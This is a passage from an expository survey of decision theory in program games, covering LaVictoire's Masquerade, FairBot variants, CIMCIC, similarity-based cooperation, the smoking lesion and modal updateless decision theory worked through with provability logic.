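3. The proof system can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so it proves "if S is provable, then S".
4. By Löb's theorem, S is provable. Q therefore finds a proof, and the agent takes 5 when it could have had 10.

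Q has to be a separate program because no proof is long enough to contain a full statement about itself.

This can happen without anyone tampering with the agent. Suppose the branch that pays 10 first runs a long computation. A genuine proof that this branch is better has to include the steps of that computation, which the spurious proof can leave out. An agent that starts with the acts likely to have the shortest proofs could then take the 5 by accident. If the computation ended in a payment of 0 instead of 10, the same agent could choose correctly for a spurious reason. Benson-Tilsen (2014) later analysed proof-searching agents that have this problem because they know too much about themselves.

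LaVictoire considered some quick repairs. Forbidding X to prove statements about its own output doesn't work, because a harmless-looking statement of arithmetic may encode the same fact, and no program can recognise every such encoding. X could instead prove only how Y would respond to each move, and look up the payoffs in a table. LaVictoire could not see how an opponent would exploit that version in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but spurious proofs could still make it take both boxes in Newcomb's problem or defect against its copy. Other researchers adopted a "chicken rule", which makes an agent take any action it proves it won't take. LaVictoire instead looked for questions whose answers don't depend on what X finally does.

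### Causal decision theory by substitution

One such question is what the payoffs are. To find U(x, y), X can substitute x and y for the two programs' outputs in the game's code and run it. In the one-player game, substituting b gives 10, whatever X later outputs. X calculates this without proving any statement of the form "if X outputs b, then ...".

```
Causal decision theory
for every pair of moves (x, y):
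    put x and y into the game's code and compute U(x, y)
try to deduce Y's move, y*
if this succeeds:
    output the x with the highest U(x, y*)
else:
    play a Nash equilibrium strategy
```

Y may choose its move by reading X's code, and the module takes this into account when it deduces y*. But once X has y*, it holds that move fixed while comparing its own moves. X therefore plays as well as possible against an opponent that ignores its code, if the module can predict that opponent. In any game, X is also unexploitable in the broader sense that either X gets at least what it would get in its worst Nash equilibrium, or Y gets no more than Y would get in that equilibrium.

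If one move strictly dominates, the program always chooses it, so it defects against its copy. LaVictoire also wrote Newcomb's problem as a two-player game, in which the predictor fills the opaque box only if it can deduce that X will one-box. With 100 in the opaque box and 1 in the transparent one, X's payoffs are:

| | Predictor fills the box | Predictor leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|
| **X one-boxes** | 100 | 0 |
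| **X two-boxes** | 101 | 1 |

The causal program two-boxes and gets 1.

The program is faithful to causal decision theory in the most important respect. The theory evaluates an act by what it would bring about if everything outside its causal influence stayed the same, and the program does this by holding y* fixed. The fallback is less faithful. An ordinary causal decision theorist who can't predict Y assigns probabilities to Y's moves and maximises expected value, but the program plays an equilibrium instead. Against an opponent that usually plays rock for reasons the module can't work out, the program would still choose rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

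LaVictoire's primer, *Decision Theories*, describes causal decision theory as a class of theories. He mentions one variant that accepts a predicted outcome only if that outcome beats X's default equilibrium. In a game with two equilibria, worth 2 and 1 to X, where mismatched moves earn nothing, X's default might be the equilibrium worth 2. X then plays its move from that equilibrium even against an opponent that always plays its move from the other one, so X gets 0 instead of 1. LaVictoire counts this program as causal, but it makes a mistake by the theory's own standard, because X's choice can't change a move that X has already deduced.

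A submitter could make the causal program cooperate with its copy by adding CliqueBot's rule, or a looser rule that also covers programs that provably behave the same way. LaVictoire rejected this as ad hoc. The patch gives no guidance for harder problems, such as games with three players, and the patched program would still miss out on cooperation with other programs that improve on causal decision theory.

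### Imitating the best constant strategy

A timeless decision theorist treats the opponent's prediction of its choice as depending on that choice. To capture this without spurious counterfactuals, LaVictoire replaced program X's code in the input of its opponent Y with a much simpler program that always makes a given move. X then tries to determine how Y would play against that simpler program.

```
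"Not quite" timeless decision theory
for each move x:
    let A(x) be the program that always outputs x
    try to deduce Y's move against A(x), and call it y(x)
if this succeeds for every x:
    output the x with the highest U(x, y(x))
else:
    play a Nash equilibrium strategy
```

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor easily works out that one constant program one-boxes and the other two-boxes. X therefore compares 100 with 1 and one-boxes. Neither step involves a statement about X's own output.

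But X defects against its own copy. With Howard's payoffs, the copy defects against CooperateBot to get 3 and against DefectBot to get 1. X deduces both moves and concludes that CooperateBot would get 0 against the copy and DefectBot would get 1. So X defects, and its copy does the same.

X may also one-box and find the box empty. This could happen if a weak predictor can analyse the constant programs but not X, which is more complicated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent could deliberately exploit X by cooperating with CooperateBot but defecting against both DefectBot and X.

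LaVictoire added a "sanity check" to fix this. Before X imitates the best constant program, it tries to deduce that Y's move against X itself will give X at least as good a result. If it can't, it plays the equilibrium strategy. The check prevents X from being exploited, but two copies of X still defect against each other, because X considers imitating only constant programs, which don't respond to their opponents.

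### Timeless decision theory as a search for deals

LaVictoire therefore gave X more programs to imitate. Let f be any rule that assigns one of X's moves to each of Y's moves, and let A(f) be a program that deduces its opponent's move y and outputs f(y). If A(f) can't deduce the move, it plays its equilibrium strategy.

```
Timeless decision theory (April 2012 version)
for each rule f:
    deduce the moves that A(f) and Y make against each other
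    let u(f) be the payoff to A(f)
choose the f with the highest u(f)
try to deduce that Y's actual move against X,
    combined with A(f)'s move, pays X at least u(f)
if this succeeds:
    output A(f)'s move
else:
    play a Nash equilibrium strategy
```

If X has n moves and Y has m, there are nᵐ rules, so the Prisoner's Dilemma has four. Two ignore the opponent's move and give CooperateBot and DefectBot. The rule "copy the opponent's move" gives FairBot, and the rule "do the opposite of the opponent's move" gives the contrarian program that Arbital matched against FairBot.

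LaVictoire described each rule as a deal offered to Y: "if I deduce that you'll do this, I'll do that". X looks for the deal with the highest payoff for itself among those Y would accept from a simple program, and the sanity check confirms that Y also accepts it from X. The programs exchange no messages, and neither has to commit in advance.

When two copies of the program play the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best deal should be FairBot's, which earns 2. If both choose it, each copy's check succeeds if it can prove that the other cooperates. Two FairBots are in the same position, so Löb's theorem appears to give mutual cooperation here too.

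Even if the algorithm works, it bargains poorly. It makes the deal it ranks highest or none at all, so two copies with different top choices may end up with no deal, even if each would have accepted a compromise from a simpler program. LaVictoire recognised this and planned to address bargaining later.

### The flaw

LaVictoire later added a warning to the top of the post that its main result, as written, was flawed. He had discussed the algorithm over the summer with other researchers, including Slepnev, who was immediately suspicious of it and turned out to be right. When LaVictoire explained the problem in another post, he renamed the algorithm Masquerade and called the simple programs it imitates "masks".

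The proof of cooperation assumes that both programs reach the sanity check with the same cooperative mask, and that each can prove this about the other. When Masquerade plays FairBot, FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that Masquerade will cooperate, so it must prove that Masquerade chooses a cooperative mask. To do that, it has to rule out that some other mask would get 3 by defecting while FairBot cooperates. No mask can do this, because FairBot never cooperates with a defector. But that depends on the soundness of FairBot's proof system, and FairBot can't prove that its proof system is sound.

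Giving FairBot a stronger proof system than Masquerade's would solve the problem in this match, but not when Masquerade plays a copy of itself. LaVictoire tried a version that compares masks in a weaker system and runs the sanity check in a stronger one. That version cooperates with FairBot but not with itself, because the weaker system can't prove that this version cooperates with FairBot.

The contrarian mask causes further trouble, because proving the result of its match with FairBot takes a stronger proof system than the one these two programs use. LaVictoire tried dropping this mask, since he saw no realistic opponent against which it would be the best choice. Masquerade still needs the two remaining masks, DefectBot and FairBot, but FairBot can't prove that it defects against DefectBot. LaVictoire then declared that the approach had failed.

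### The repair

He soon fixed the problem. The repaired version for the Prisoner's Dilemma keeps only the DefectBot and FairBot masks and changes how FairBot searches. The searches use PA and the stronger systems PA+1, PA+2 and so on. N is any fixed number greater than 4.

```
New FairBot
input: the opponent's source code X
for i = 0, 1, ..., N − 1:
    if PA+i proves that X(New FairBot) = C: cooperate
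    if PA+i proves that X(New FairBot) = D: defect
defect

Masquerade
input: the opponent's source code X
for each mask, DefectBot and New FairBot:
    using PA, PA+1, ... in turn, look for a proof of
        the moves that the mask and X make against each other
choose the mask with the highest proved payoff
if that payoff is higher than for mutual defection:
    using PA, PA+1, ... in turn, look for a proof that
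        X treats Masquerade as it treats the mask
    if there is one: make the mask's move
defect
```

The original FairBot defects only when its whole search fails, and a program needs a stronger proof system to prove that the search failed. The new FairBot can also defect when it finds a proof that its opponent defects. At each level, it searches for a proof of cooperation first, because mutual defection between two copies would otherwise be just as easy to prove as mutual cooperation.

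LaVictoire then proved the results in order, moving to a stronger system whenever he had to rule out a contrary proof in a weaker one:

| Result | System that proves it |
|---|---|
| DefectBot defects against everyone | PA |
| New FairBot cooperates with its copy | PA |
| New FairBot defects against DefectBot | PA+1 |
| Masquerade defects against DefectBot | PA+3 |
| Masquerade and New FairBot cooperate | PA+3 |
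| Masquerade cooperates with its copy | PA+4 |

The third row needs PA+1 because PA can't exclude the possibility that New FairBot first finds a proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates. Wei Dai noticed a similar gap in the fifth row. LaVictoire had assumed that PA+3 could rule out a misleading proof in one of the weaker systems, but PA+3 can't assume its own consistency. Benja Fallenstein filled the gap by showing that such a proof would imply both that PA+3 is consistent and that it proves contradictory statements, so PA+3 can rule out the misleading proof.

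The main claim of the April post therefore holds for the repaired algorithm in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Masquerade is also unexploitable, because it cooperates only after proving that its opponent cooperates. LaVictoire sketched an extension to other games, with a mask for every constant strategy and for every deal that is better for both players than an equilibrium. He had proved only the Prisoner's Dilemma case, and he did not know what would happen between two Masquerades with different hierarchies of proof systems.

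Masquerade as written is also not quite a program, because no algorithm can decide whether PA+i proves a given statement. LaVictoire expected a runnable version to need a series of proof budgets, each exponentially larger than the last. The larger budget lets a program confirm that a smaller search fails by checking every possible proof within the smaller budget.

The table below gives the results for the whole series, with Howard's payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma. These results hold if the inference modules are strong enough to analyse the simple opponents.

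| Program | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Newcomb predictor | Its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | defects, 3, unless a spurious proof misleads it | defects, 1, unless a spurious proof misleads it | depends on which proofs it finds | depends on which proofs it finds |
| **Causal** | defects, 3 | defects, 1 | two-boxes, 1 | defects, 1 |
| **Causal with CliqueBot's rule** | defects, 3 | defects, 1 | two-boxes, 1 | cooperates, 2 |
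| **"Not quite" timeless** | defects, 3 | defects, 1 | one-boxes, 100, or 0 if the predictor is too weak | defects, 1 |
| **Timeless, April 2012** | defects, 3 | defects, 1 | one-boxes, 100, if the predictor is strong enough | cooperation claimed, but the proof fails |
| **Masquerade, repaired** | defects, 3 | defects, 1 | one-boxes, 100 | cooperates, 2 |

The last entry under the Newcomb predictor follows from the match with New FairBot, because a predictor that searches for proofs the same way is New FairBot with its moves renamed, and X's payoffs have the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

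### Is Masquerade timeless decision theory?

In April, LaVictoire thought the name fit the algorithm. Yudkowsky had said that a timeless agent cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly when its opponent would one-box in a Newcomb problem with that agent as the predictor, and the algorithm seemed to do this. By the time LaVictoire published the flaw, he no longer thought the name fit.

The later judgement is the better one. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* extends the networks of causal decision theory to represent computations whose results are correlated, including the decision-maker's own. The agent considers what would follow if its computation had a different output. Masquerade has no such network and doesn't evaluate that counterfactual. It avoids spurious counterfactuals by checking how its opponent treats two other programs, so it doesn't explain what "if my computation output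 C" means for a computation that outputs D. Masquerade also needs to be told which part of the world is its opponent.

A timeless agent cooperates with a copy of itself because the copy's output is its own output. But Masquerade treats a copy like any other opponent and needs proofs in PA+4 to cooperate.

A program can get Masquerade's results without anything like timeless reasoning. Wei Dai proposed a much simpler program, OpportunisticBot, which first makes a short search for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. If it finds one, it defects. Otherwise it makes a much longer search for the same proof, cooperating if it finds one and defecting if it doesn't. CooperateBot's cooperation is easy to prove, so OpportunisticBot exploits it. Against a copy, the short search can't succeed, because the copy's short search would succeed too, and the copy would defect, making the proof false.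 The long search can confirm that the short search fails by checking every short proof, and Löb's theorem then leads both copies to cooperate.

LaVictoire objected that the short search would miss a CooperateBot that wastes enough time before cooperating, so OpportunisticBot would cooperate with it and lose a point. Wei Dai answered that a slow FairBot could similarly cause Masquerade to fail to reach mutual cooperation. Barasz and colleagues, including LaVictoire, later published PrudentBot, which uses just two tests to match Masquerade's results against CooperateBot, DefectBot and a copy of itself.

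One of LaVictoire's examples shows that Masquerade and timeless decision theory can recommend different moves. StupidBot cooperates with a program exactly when PA+4 proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. Masquerade finds that StupidBot defects against the DefectBot mask and cooperates with the FairBot mask, so it imitates FairBot, passes the sanity check and gets 2. But StupidBot's move depends only on a prediction of how Masquerade plays against FairBot, not of how it plays against StupidBot. Masquerade could therefore have defected against StupidBot and gotten 3, as a timeless agent should.

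## Evidential decision theory written as a program

LaVictoire's programs choose a move by working out how the opponent would respond to each option. An evidential decision theorist asks how likely the opponent is to cooperate given each choice the agent could make. Let a be the probability that the opponent cooperates if the agent cooperates, and b the probability if the agent defects. With Howard's payoffs, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2a and defecting has an expected payoff of 1 + 2b, so the agent cooperates when a exceeds b by more than one half.

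The values of a and b are hard to define for a program that can read both source codes. The two texts fix both moves, and once the program has worked out both, its own move gives no further evidence about the other. If it is certain to defect, a is conditional on an event of probability zero, and the usual formula divides by zero. Philosophical examples avoid this by stipulating the numbers. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), for instance, uses the statement of Newcomb's problem to set the probability that the opaque box is full at 1 if the agent one-boxes and 0 if the agent two-boxes. A program game doesn't come with such numbers, so researchers have tried two substitutes, a proof that connects the two moves and a score for how alike the two programs are.

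### The case for cooperating with a near-copy

Both substitutes draw on an argument from the 1970s. *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (Brams, 1975) described the Prisoner's Dilemma as a "symmetricized" Newcomb's problem, in which both players are predictable instead of one. In 1979 David Lewis reached a similar conclusion by removing the inessential parts of Newcomb's problem. He argued that the million only has to depend on a process that could have been used to predict the choice, even if nobody predicts it beforehand or at all. The best such process is a simulation, in which a replica of the agent faces a replica of the problem. If the other prisoner is enough like the agent, that prisoner is already such a replica.

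The likeness doesn't have to be perfect. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers an opponent guaranteed to make the same move as the agent 90 per cent of the time, and calls cooperation prudent. With Howard's payoffs, a match rate above 75 per cent is enough.

Lewis and many other decision theorists reject the cooperative conclusion. They hold that defection is rational even against a perfect copy because it dominates. Leslie (1991) thought that Lewis's own points favored cooperation. He imagined a universe whose other half contains an exact double of each person. Someone who throws a stone at a bird here can be sure that their double does the same there. Leslie called this "quasi-causing", which isn't true causation but guarantees the other bird's death just as well.

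### CIMCIC and DIMDID

In a program game, a guarantee of this kind can be a theorem about two pieces of code. Critch and colleagues built a program called CIMCIC around such a guarantee. The name stands for "Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation from the opponent". Duclaux and colleagues also study DIMDID, which is CIMCIC with cooperation and defection swapped.

```
CIMCIC(k)
input: the opponent's source code X
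search for a proof of at most k characters that
    if CIMCIC(k) cooperates with X, X cooperates with CIMCIC(k)
if there is one:
    cooperate
else:
    defect

DIMDID(k)
input: the opponent's source code X
search for a proof of at most k characters that
    if DIMDID(k) defects against X, X defects against DIMDID(k)
if there is one:
    defect
else:
    cooperate
```

CIMCIC is unexploitable if its proof system is sound. It cooperates only when it has proved that if it cooperates, the opponent cooperates. Since the proof system is sound, that conditional is true, so whenever CIMCIC cooperates, the opponent does too.

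The "if" in this code is a material conditional, which is true whenever its first half is false. A conditional probability ignores those cases. Suppose an observer thinks a program cooperates with probability 0.1, and that its opponent never cooperates when the program does. The probability that the opponent cooperates, given that the program does, is 0. But the material conditional "if the program cooperates, the opponent cooperates" has probability 0.9, because it is false only in the 10 per cent of cases where the program cooperates.

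Material conditionals produced the spurious counterfactuals that could mislead naive decision theory. CIMCIC avoids them because it cooperates when it proves its conditional, which makes the first half true. If it proved that it would defect, the conditional would follow immediately and it would cooperate instead. A sound system with no limit on proof length therefore never proves that CIMCIC defects. CIMCIC does defect against DefectBot, for example, but Oesterheld notes that the proof needs the extra assumption that PA is consistent.

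CIMCIC still isn't an evidential decision theorist, because it considers only what follows from cooperating. Against CooperateBot, a and b are both 1, so an evidential agent defects and gets 3. CIMCIC can prove that CooperateBot cooperates, which is enough to prove the conditional, so it cooperates and gets 2.

DIMDID departs from the theory even more clearly. When it meets an exact copy, "if I defect, you defect" is trivial to prove, because both halves describe the same move. An evidential decision theorist would see this as a reason not to defect, since mutual defection gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives each player 2, but DIMDID defects because of it. Two CIMCICs are correlated in the same way as two DIMDIDs, but they get 2 each instead of 1 because, as with DUPOC and CUPOD, the programs differ in which move needs a proof.

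### Why CIMCIC is FairBot with unlimited proofs

Let p be the statement that CIMCIC cooperates with its opponent, and q the statement that the opponent cooperates with CIMCIC. Without a limit on proof length, the rules of CIMCIC and FairBot are

CIMCIC: p ↔ □(p → q)

FairBot: p ↔ □q.

To compare them, put FairBot's condition □q in place of p on the right-hand side of CIMCIC's rule. The result is □(□q → q), which turns out to be equivalent to □q:

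| Step | Provable statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □(□q → q) → □q | Löb's theorem |
| 2 | □q → □(□q → q) | if q is provable, so is any conditional that ends in q |
| 3 | □q ↔ □(□q → q) | steps 1 and 2 |

Step 3 shows that □q is a solution of CIMCIC's rule. Since p occurs only inside a box in that rule, the fixed-point theorem of provability logic implies that all its solutions are provably equivalent. CIMCIC's rule therefore gives p ↔ □q, which is FairBot's rule. The argument holds for any statement q, including one about an opponent that is itself reasoning about CIMCIC. Swapping cooperation and defection in the argument proves that DIMDID defects exactly when PA proves that its opponent defects, as CUPOD does with unlimited proofs.

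*Is there only one FairBot?* uses the same method to reduce p ↔ □(p ↔ q), Slepnev's rule from *AI cooperation in practice*, to FairBot's rule. Slepnev was formalising a suggestion by Yudkowsky that also sounds evidential: cooperate if and only if you expect the other player to cooperate exactly when you do.

Payor's condition places the "if" differently: p ↔ □(□p → q). *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* explains it in terms of betrayal, meaning defecting against someone who provably cooperates. A player with this rule cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent won't betray it. The proof that two such players cooperate is short. Suppose player 1 provably cooperates. Then player 1 provably doesn't betray player 2, so player 2 cooperates. This reasoning proves that player 2 doesn't betray player 1, so player 1 cooperates, and by symmetry so does player 2. Löb's theorem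 is needed only to show that the rule is equivalent to FairBot's.

With unlimited proofs, then, replacing "you cooperate" with "if I cooperate, you cooperate" does not produce a different decision theory.

### What changes when proofs are limited

The reduction does not account for proof length. A proof of q becomes a proof of "if p, then q" with a few extra characters. Deriving q from the conditional also requires proving p by checking that CIMCIC's search succeeded, and the combined proof may be longer than k. CIMCIC could therefore find a proof of its conditional in a match where a direct search for a proof of q with the same length limit would fail.

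The conditional can also be much easier to prove. An ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's move, so "if I cooperate, you cooperate" follows directly from its code. Oesterheld needs Löb's theorem to show that DUPOC cooperates with this opponent, but not to show that CIMCIC does.

Critch and colleagues proved that, for large k, CIMCIC(k) cooperates with its own copy and with DUPOC(k). Duclaux and colleagues compared CIMCIC with DUPOC against the eight programs in their main library. Some of the results depend on whether a program can prove within its budget that another search fails, but if it can't, CIMCIC and DUPOC make the same move against all eight. Another program, written to detect DUPOC's exact text, defects against DUPOC but cooperates with CIMCIC, so CIMCIC gets at least 2 from the match and DUPOC gets 1.

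Nobody has settled the match between CIMCIC and CUPOD. With unlimited proofs, CIMCIC plays like FairBot and exploits CUPOD. With limited proofs, three outcomes remain possible:

| Result of the searches | CIMCIC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIMCIC proves its conditional | C | C |
| CIMCIC fails, and CUPOD proves that CIMCIC defects | D | D |
| both fail | D | C |

Duclaux and colleagues showed that proving either search successful would also settle the bounded consistency problem. The symmetry argument they used for DUPOC and CUPOD doesn't help, because swapping the moves turns CIMCIC into DIMDID. The argument does settle the match between CIMCIC and DIMDID, which must make opposite moves. Since CIMCIC is unexploitable, it defects and DIMDID cooperates.

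### Programs that see only how similar they are

CIMCIC needs its opponent's full source code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which each submitter enters a policy that receives only one number about its opponent and then chooses a move. The number measures how much the two policies differ, usually with some random noise.

In the simplest example, each policy has a threshold and cooperates if the number it receives is at or below that threshold. The number is the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus noise, which is drawn separately for each policy and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. When both thresholds are 1, the gap is 0, so neither policy ever receives a number above 1 and both always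 cooperate.

Suppose player 1 lowers the threshold to 1 − d, where d is at most one half. The gap is now d, so player 1's policy cooperates with probability 1 − 2d and player 2's with probability 1 − d. In this game, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. Player 1's expected payoff is therefore

1 − (1 − 2d) + 3(1 − d) = 3 − d.

Player 1 loses d by becoming less cooperative, because the change also makes the policies less alike. Player 1 loses even more by lowering the threshold further, and raising it makes only the other policy less cooperative. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium. With Howard's payoffs, the same calculation gives a payoff of exactly 2 for every d up to one half, so a submitter who deviates slightly neither gains nor loses.

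There are other equilibria besides cooperation. Both players can choose any other threshold between 0 and 1, as long as it is the same one, or they can choose thresholds so low that they always defect. The equilibria also depend on the noise. With Howard's payoffs and normally distributed noise, they are the pairs of equal thresholds no higher than the noise's most likely value, so each policy cooperates at most half the time.

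Oesterheld and colleagues also proved a folk theorem. In any two-player game, a pair of strategies can be an equilibrium under some measure of difference exactly when each player gets at least their minimax value. The measure they construct is 0 if both submitters enter the intended policies and 1 if either deviates, and a policy that receives a 1 punishes its opponent. This is Tennenholtz's construction with the comparison moved from the programs into the measure.

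A measure of this kind doesn't have to track similarity in any ordinary sense. It may rate two identical policies as different and still, with Howard's payoffs, sustain an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and gets 4/3, while the other cooperates two thirds of the time and gets 7/3.

A second theorem rules out such lopsided results under stricter conditions. The game must be symmetric between the players, and each payoff must be a sum of separate contributions from the two moves, as in Howard's table. The measure must be symmetric and must never rate a different policy as closer than an exact copy. It must also let a player adopt nearly any strategy while appearing as different from the opponent as possible. Under these conditions, both players receive the same payoff in any equilibrium where no other equilibrium would make one player better off without making the other worse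 off. A player who earned less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. Text matching and simulation do not select a fair outcome in this way.

To test whether machine learning could reach these equilibria, the researchers trained neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players get −1 for full cooperation and −5 for full defection. They trained two networks in turns, each to do as well as possible against the other. In 26 runs starting from random networks, the players generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26. In another 28 runs, they first trained each network to do well against its own copy and against randomly generated networks. Of these, 26 reached a partly cooperative equilibrium, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, much as one would expect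 from the second theorem.

The preliminary training taught the networks to cooperate with similar policies and defect against different ones, and they lost some of this cooperation in the later training. The experiment is therefore better evidence that similarity-based cooperation can persist through self-interested training than that such training would produce it.

CIMCIC detects whether one move implies another, and similarity between programs is only one possible reason for that. For example, it cooperates with CooperateBot, which is nothing like it. Oesterheld and colleagues describe CIMCIC as similarity-based and say that FairBot is not, but this distinction is hard to maintain because the two programs make the same moves when proofs are unlimited.

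### The smoking lesion

In all these games, the moves are connected because a program reads its opponent's code or sees a score based on it. Evidential decision theory also responds to correlations that arise without reading or prediction, as in the smoking lesion case. Suppose half of all people have the lesion, which always causes cancer, and nobody else gets cancer. Ninety per cent of people with the lesion smoke, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. Smoking adds 1 to a person's utility and cancer subtracts 10.

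An agent who treats smoking as evidence of the lesion values smoking at 1 − 9 = −8, because 90 per cent of smokers have the lesion. The agent values abstaining at −1, because only 10 per cent of abstainers have it. Yet smoking is better by 1 whether or not the agent has the lesion. People with the lesion get −9 if they smoke and −10 if they abstain, and people without it get 1 and 0.

A standard program game can't include the smoking lesion problem. The payoffs depend only on the moves, and the moves depend only on the two programs' texts and perhaps some random numbers. Nothing in the game can, like the lesion, both influence a program's choice and directly change its payoff. This is a serious gap because evidential and timeless decision theory disagree about smoking, while they both recommend one-boxing and cooperating with a copy, which program games can test.

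*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) allows for shared causes in its diagram of the Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, both players might have learned decision theory at college or received a briefing before the game. According to the paper, evidential decision theory can't choose a move without explicit probabilities for these causes. In a tournament, such causes would affect the submitters before they wrote their programs.

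Adding a lesion to the game itself is harder than it looks. Suppose the organiser secretly tosses a coin for each program and deducts 10 points if it lands heads. The program runs the same way in either case, so its move is no evidence about the coin. The organiser could create a correlation by changing the output to "smoke" 80 per cent of the time after heads and to "abstain" 80 per cent of the time after tails. If a program outputs each move half the time, the recorded moves then match the figures above. But the program's original output is still no evidence about the coin, so an evidential program that considers its own output would choose "smoke", just as a causal program would.

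The output is evidence of how the coin landed only if the coin affects the computation that produces the output. The organiser could write two versions of a program, one of which smokes more often, and let the coin decide which one runs. The organiser would need to tell each version how often both versions smoke, but prevent it from detecting which version it is. If it could read its own code, it could already determine how the coin had landed, and its choice would add no further evidence. Some defenders of evidential decision theory make a similar point, known as the tickle defence, about people, who can notice a craving for cigarettes before they decide.

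The two versions would also have to keep behaving differently after doing the evidential calculation. If both concluded that they should abstain, abstaining would no longer be a sign that the coin had landed tails. Even if the organiser solved this, the programs would be unable to read their own code, which they can do in an ordinary program game. The problem would also not be extensional, because the 10-point penalty would depend on which version was running, regardless of its move.

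## Updateless decision theory written in provability logic

Updateless decision theory mainly concerns agents that learn something before they choose. An updateless agent follows the rule that looked best before it learned this, even when doing so now seems to bring only a loss.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described the standard example in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a reliable and honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000 only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it gains nothing by paying.

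Before the toss, the rule "pay if asked" was worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950,

and the rule "refuse" was worth nothing. Omega's predictions don't have to be very good for this to hold. Paying costs $50 on average. If Omega is more likely by d to predict payment from an agent that pays than from one that refuses, paying also adds $5,000 × d to the expected prize. The rule "pay" is therefore better whenever d is more than one percentage point.

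According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay after the toss, although both would have agreed if asked early enough. The evidential agent would agree at any time before it learns how the coin landed, but the causal agent would agree only before Omega examines it. After that, the causal agent's choice can't affect the prediction, so it refuses even if it hasn't yet seen the coin.

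One of Nesov's readers objected that there could equally be a "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to agents that would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose the agent expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. The objection doesn't refute the updateless answer, but it shows how much that answer depends on the agent's initial probabilities, which an updateless agent never replaces with better estimates.

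### Wei Dai's proposal

Wei Dai proposed the theory later in 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. His agent is a program S that receives a string X containing all its memories and observations, and returns an output Y. The world is another program, which calls S at one or more points. For each possible Y, S evaluates how the world program would run if S returned Y on input X, then returns the Y that leads to the best run. If another program always gives the same output as S, S's choice also determines that program's output.

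Counterfactual mugging then looks like this:

```
World
input: the result of the coin toss
if the coin landed tails:
    if S("tails") = pay: the agent loses 100
if the coin landed heads:
    if Omega predicts that S("tails") = pay: the agent gains 10,000
```

When S receives the input "tails", it still gives a weight of one half to each run, including the one in which the coin landed heads. It calculates that its output on "tails" affects both runs, so it pays.

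S never explicitly updates its probabilities, but it acts as though it did when the problem requires it. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. As someone draws the balls one by one, the agent states the probability that the next ball is red, and a logarithmic rule scores its accuracy. Its answer after one red ball affects the score only in the runs where the first ball is red. In those runs, four of the nine remaining balls are red, so the best answer is 4/9, the same as ordinary updating gives. In counterfactual mugging, the two methods give different answers because the output on "tails" also affects the outcome of the run where the coin lands heads.

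Dai did not specify the "mathematical intuition" subroutine that S uses to predict how the world would run for each possible output. Slepnev and Nesov replaced it with a search for proofs.

### A universe that runs the agent

Slepnev wrote Newcomb's problem as a single program in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory:

```
Universe
put 1,000 in the transparent box
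if Agent() = one-box:
    put 1,000,000 in the opaque box
if Agent() = one-box:
    pay out the opaque box
else:
    pay out both boxes
```

The first call to the agent is the prediction and the second is the actual choice. The agent has access to the universe's source code and its own. It has to reason about the universe by proving things about it, because running the universe would run the agent, which would run the universe again.

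Slepnev later moved this model into provability logic. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) explains that a universe can run the agent, so its formula may mention the agent's action anywhere. The agent can only reason about the universe, so its formula may mention the universe only inside boxes, which mean "it is provable that".

Take a universe that pays 10 if the agent takes act 1 and 5 if it takes act 2. Let a be the statement "the agent takes act 1" and u the statement "the universe pays 10". Suppose the agent takes act 1 exactly when it can prove that doing so pays 10. Then

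u ↔ a

a ↔ □(a → u).

Substituting a for u in the second line gives a ↔ □(a → a). Since a → a is trivially provable, a is true, so the agent takes act 1 and gets 10.

In general, a decision problem is a universe with a slot for an agent, and a decision theory is an agent with a slot for a universe. There can be any number of acts and outcomes. Filling each slot with the other formula defines the agent's act in terms of itself, but only inside boxes. The fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, just as it does for a match between two modal agents. So every such decision theory chooses a definite act in every such problem, and anyone can find that act by filling in a table world by world.

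### Modal UDT on Newcomb's problem

Slepnev's algorithm in its modal form is short:

```
Modal UDT
for each outcome, from best to worst:
    for each act, in a fixed order:
        if PA proves "if I take this act, I get this outcome":
            take this act
take the default act
```

In Newcomb's problem, the outcomes from best to worst are $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and nothing. The universe's code implies that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, and PA can prove both facts without using any facts about the agent. No act leads to $1,001,000, so the agent should pass over that outcome and then one-box, and the table shows that it does. The middle columns give the first three searches, and the agent acts on the first one that succeeds.

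| World | "If I one-box, I get $1,001,000" | "If I two-box, I get $1,001,000" | "If I one-box, I get $1,000,000" | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | proof | proof | proof | one-box |
| 1 | no proof | proof | proof | two-box |
| 2 | no proof | no proof | proof | one-box |
| all later worlds | no proof | no proof | proof | one-box |

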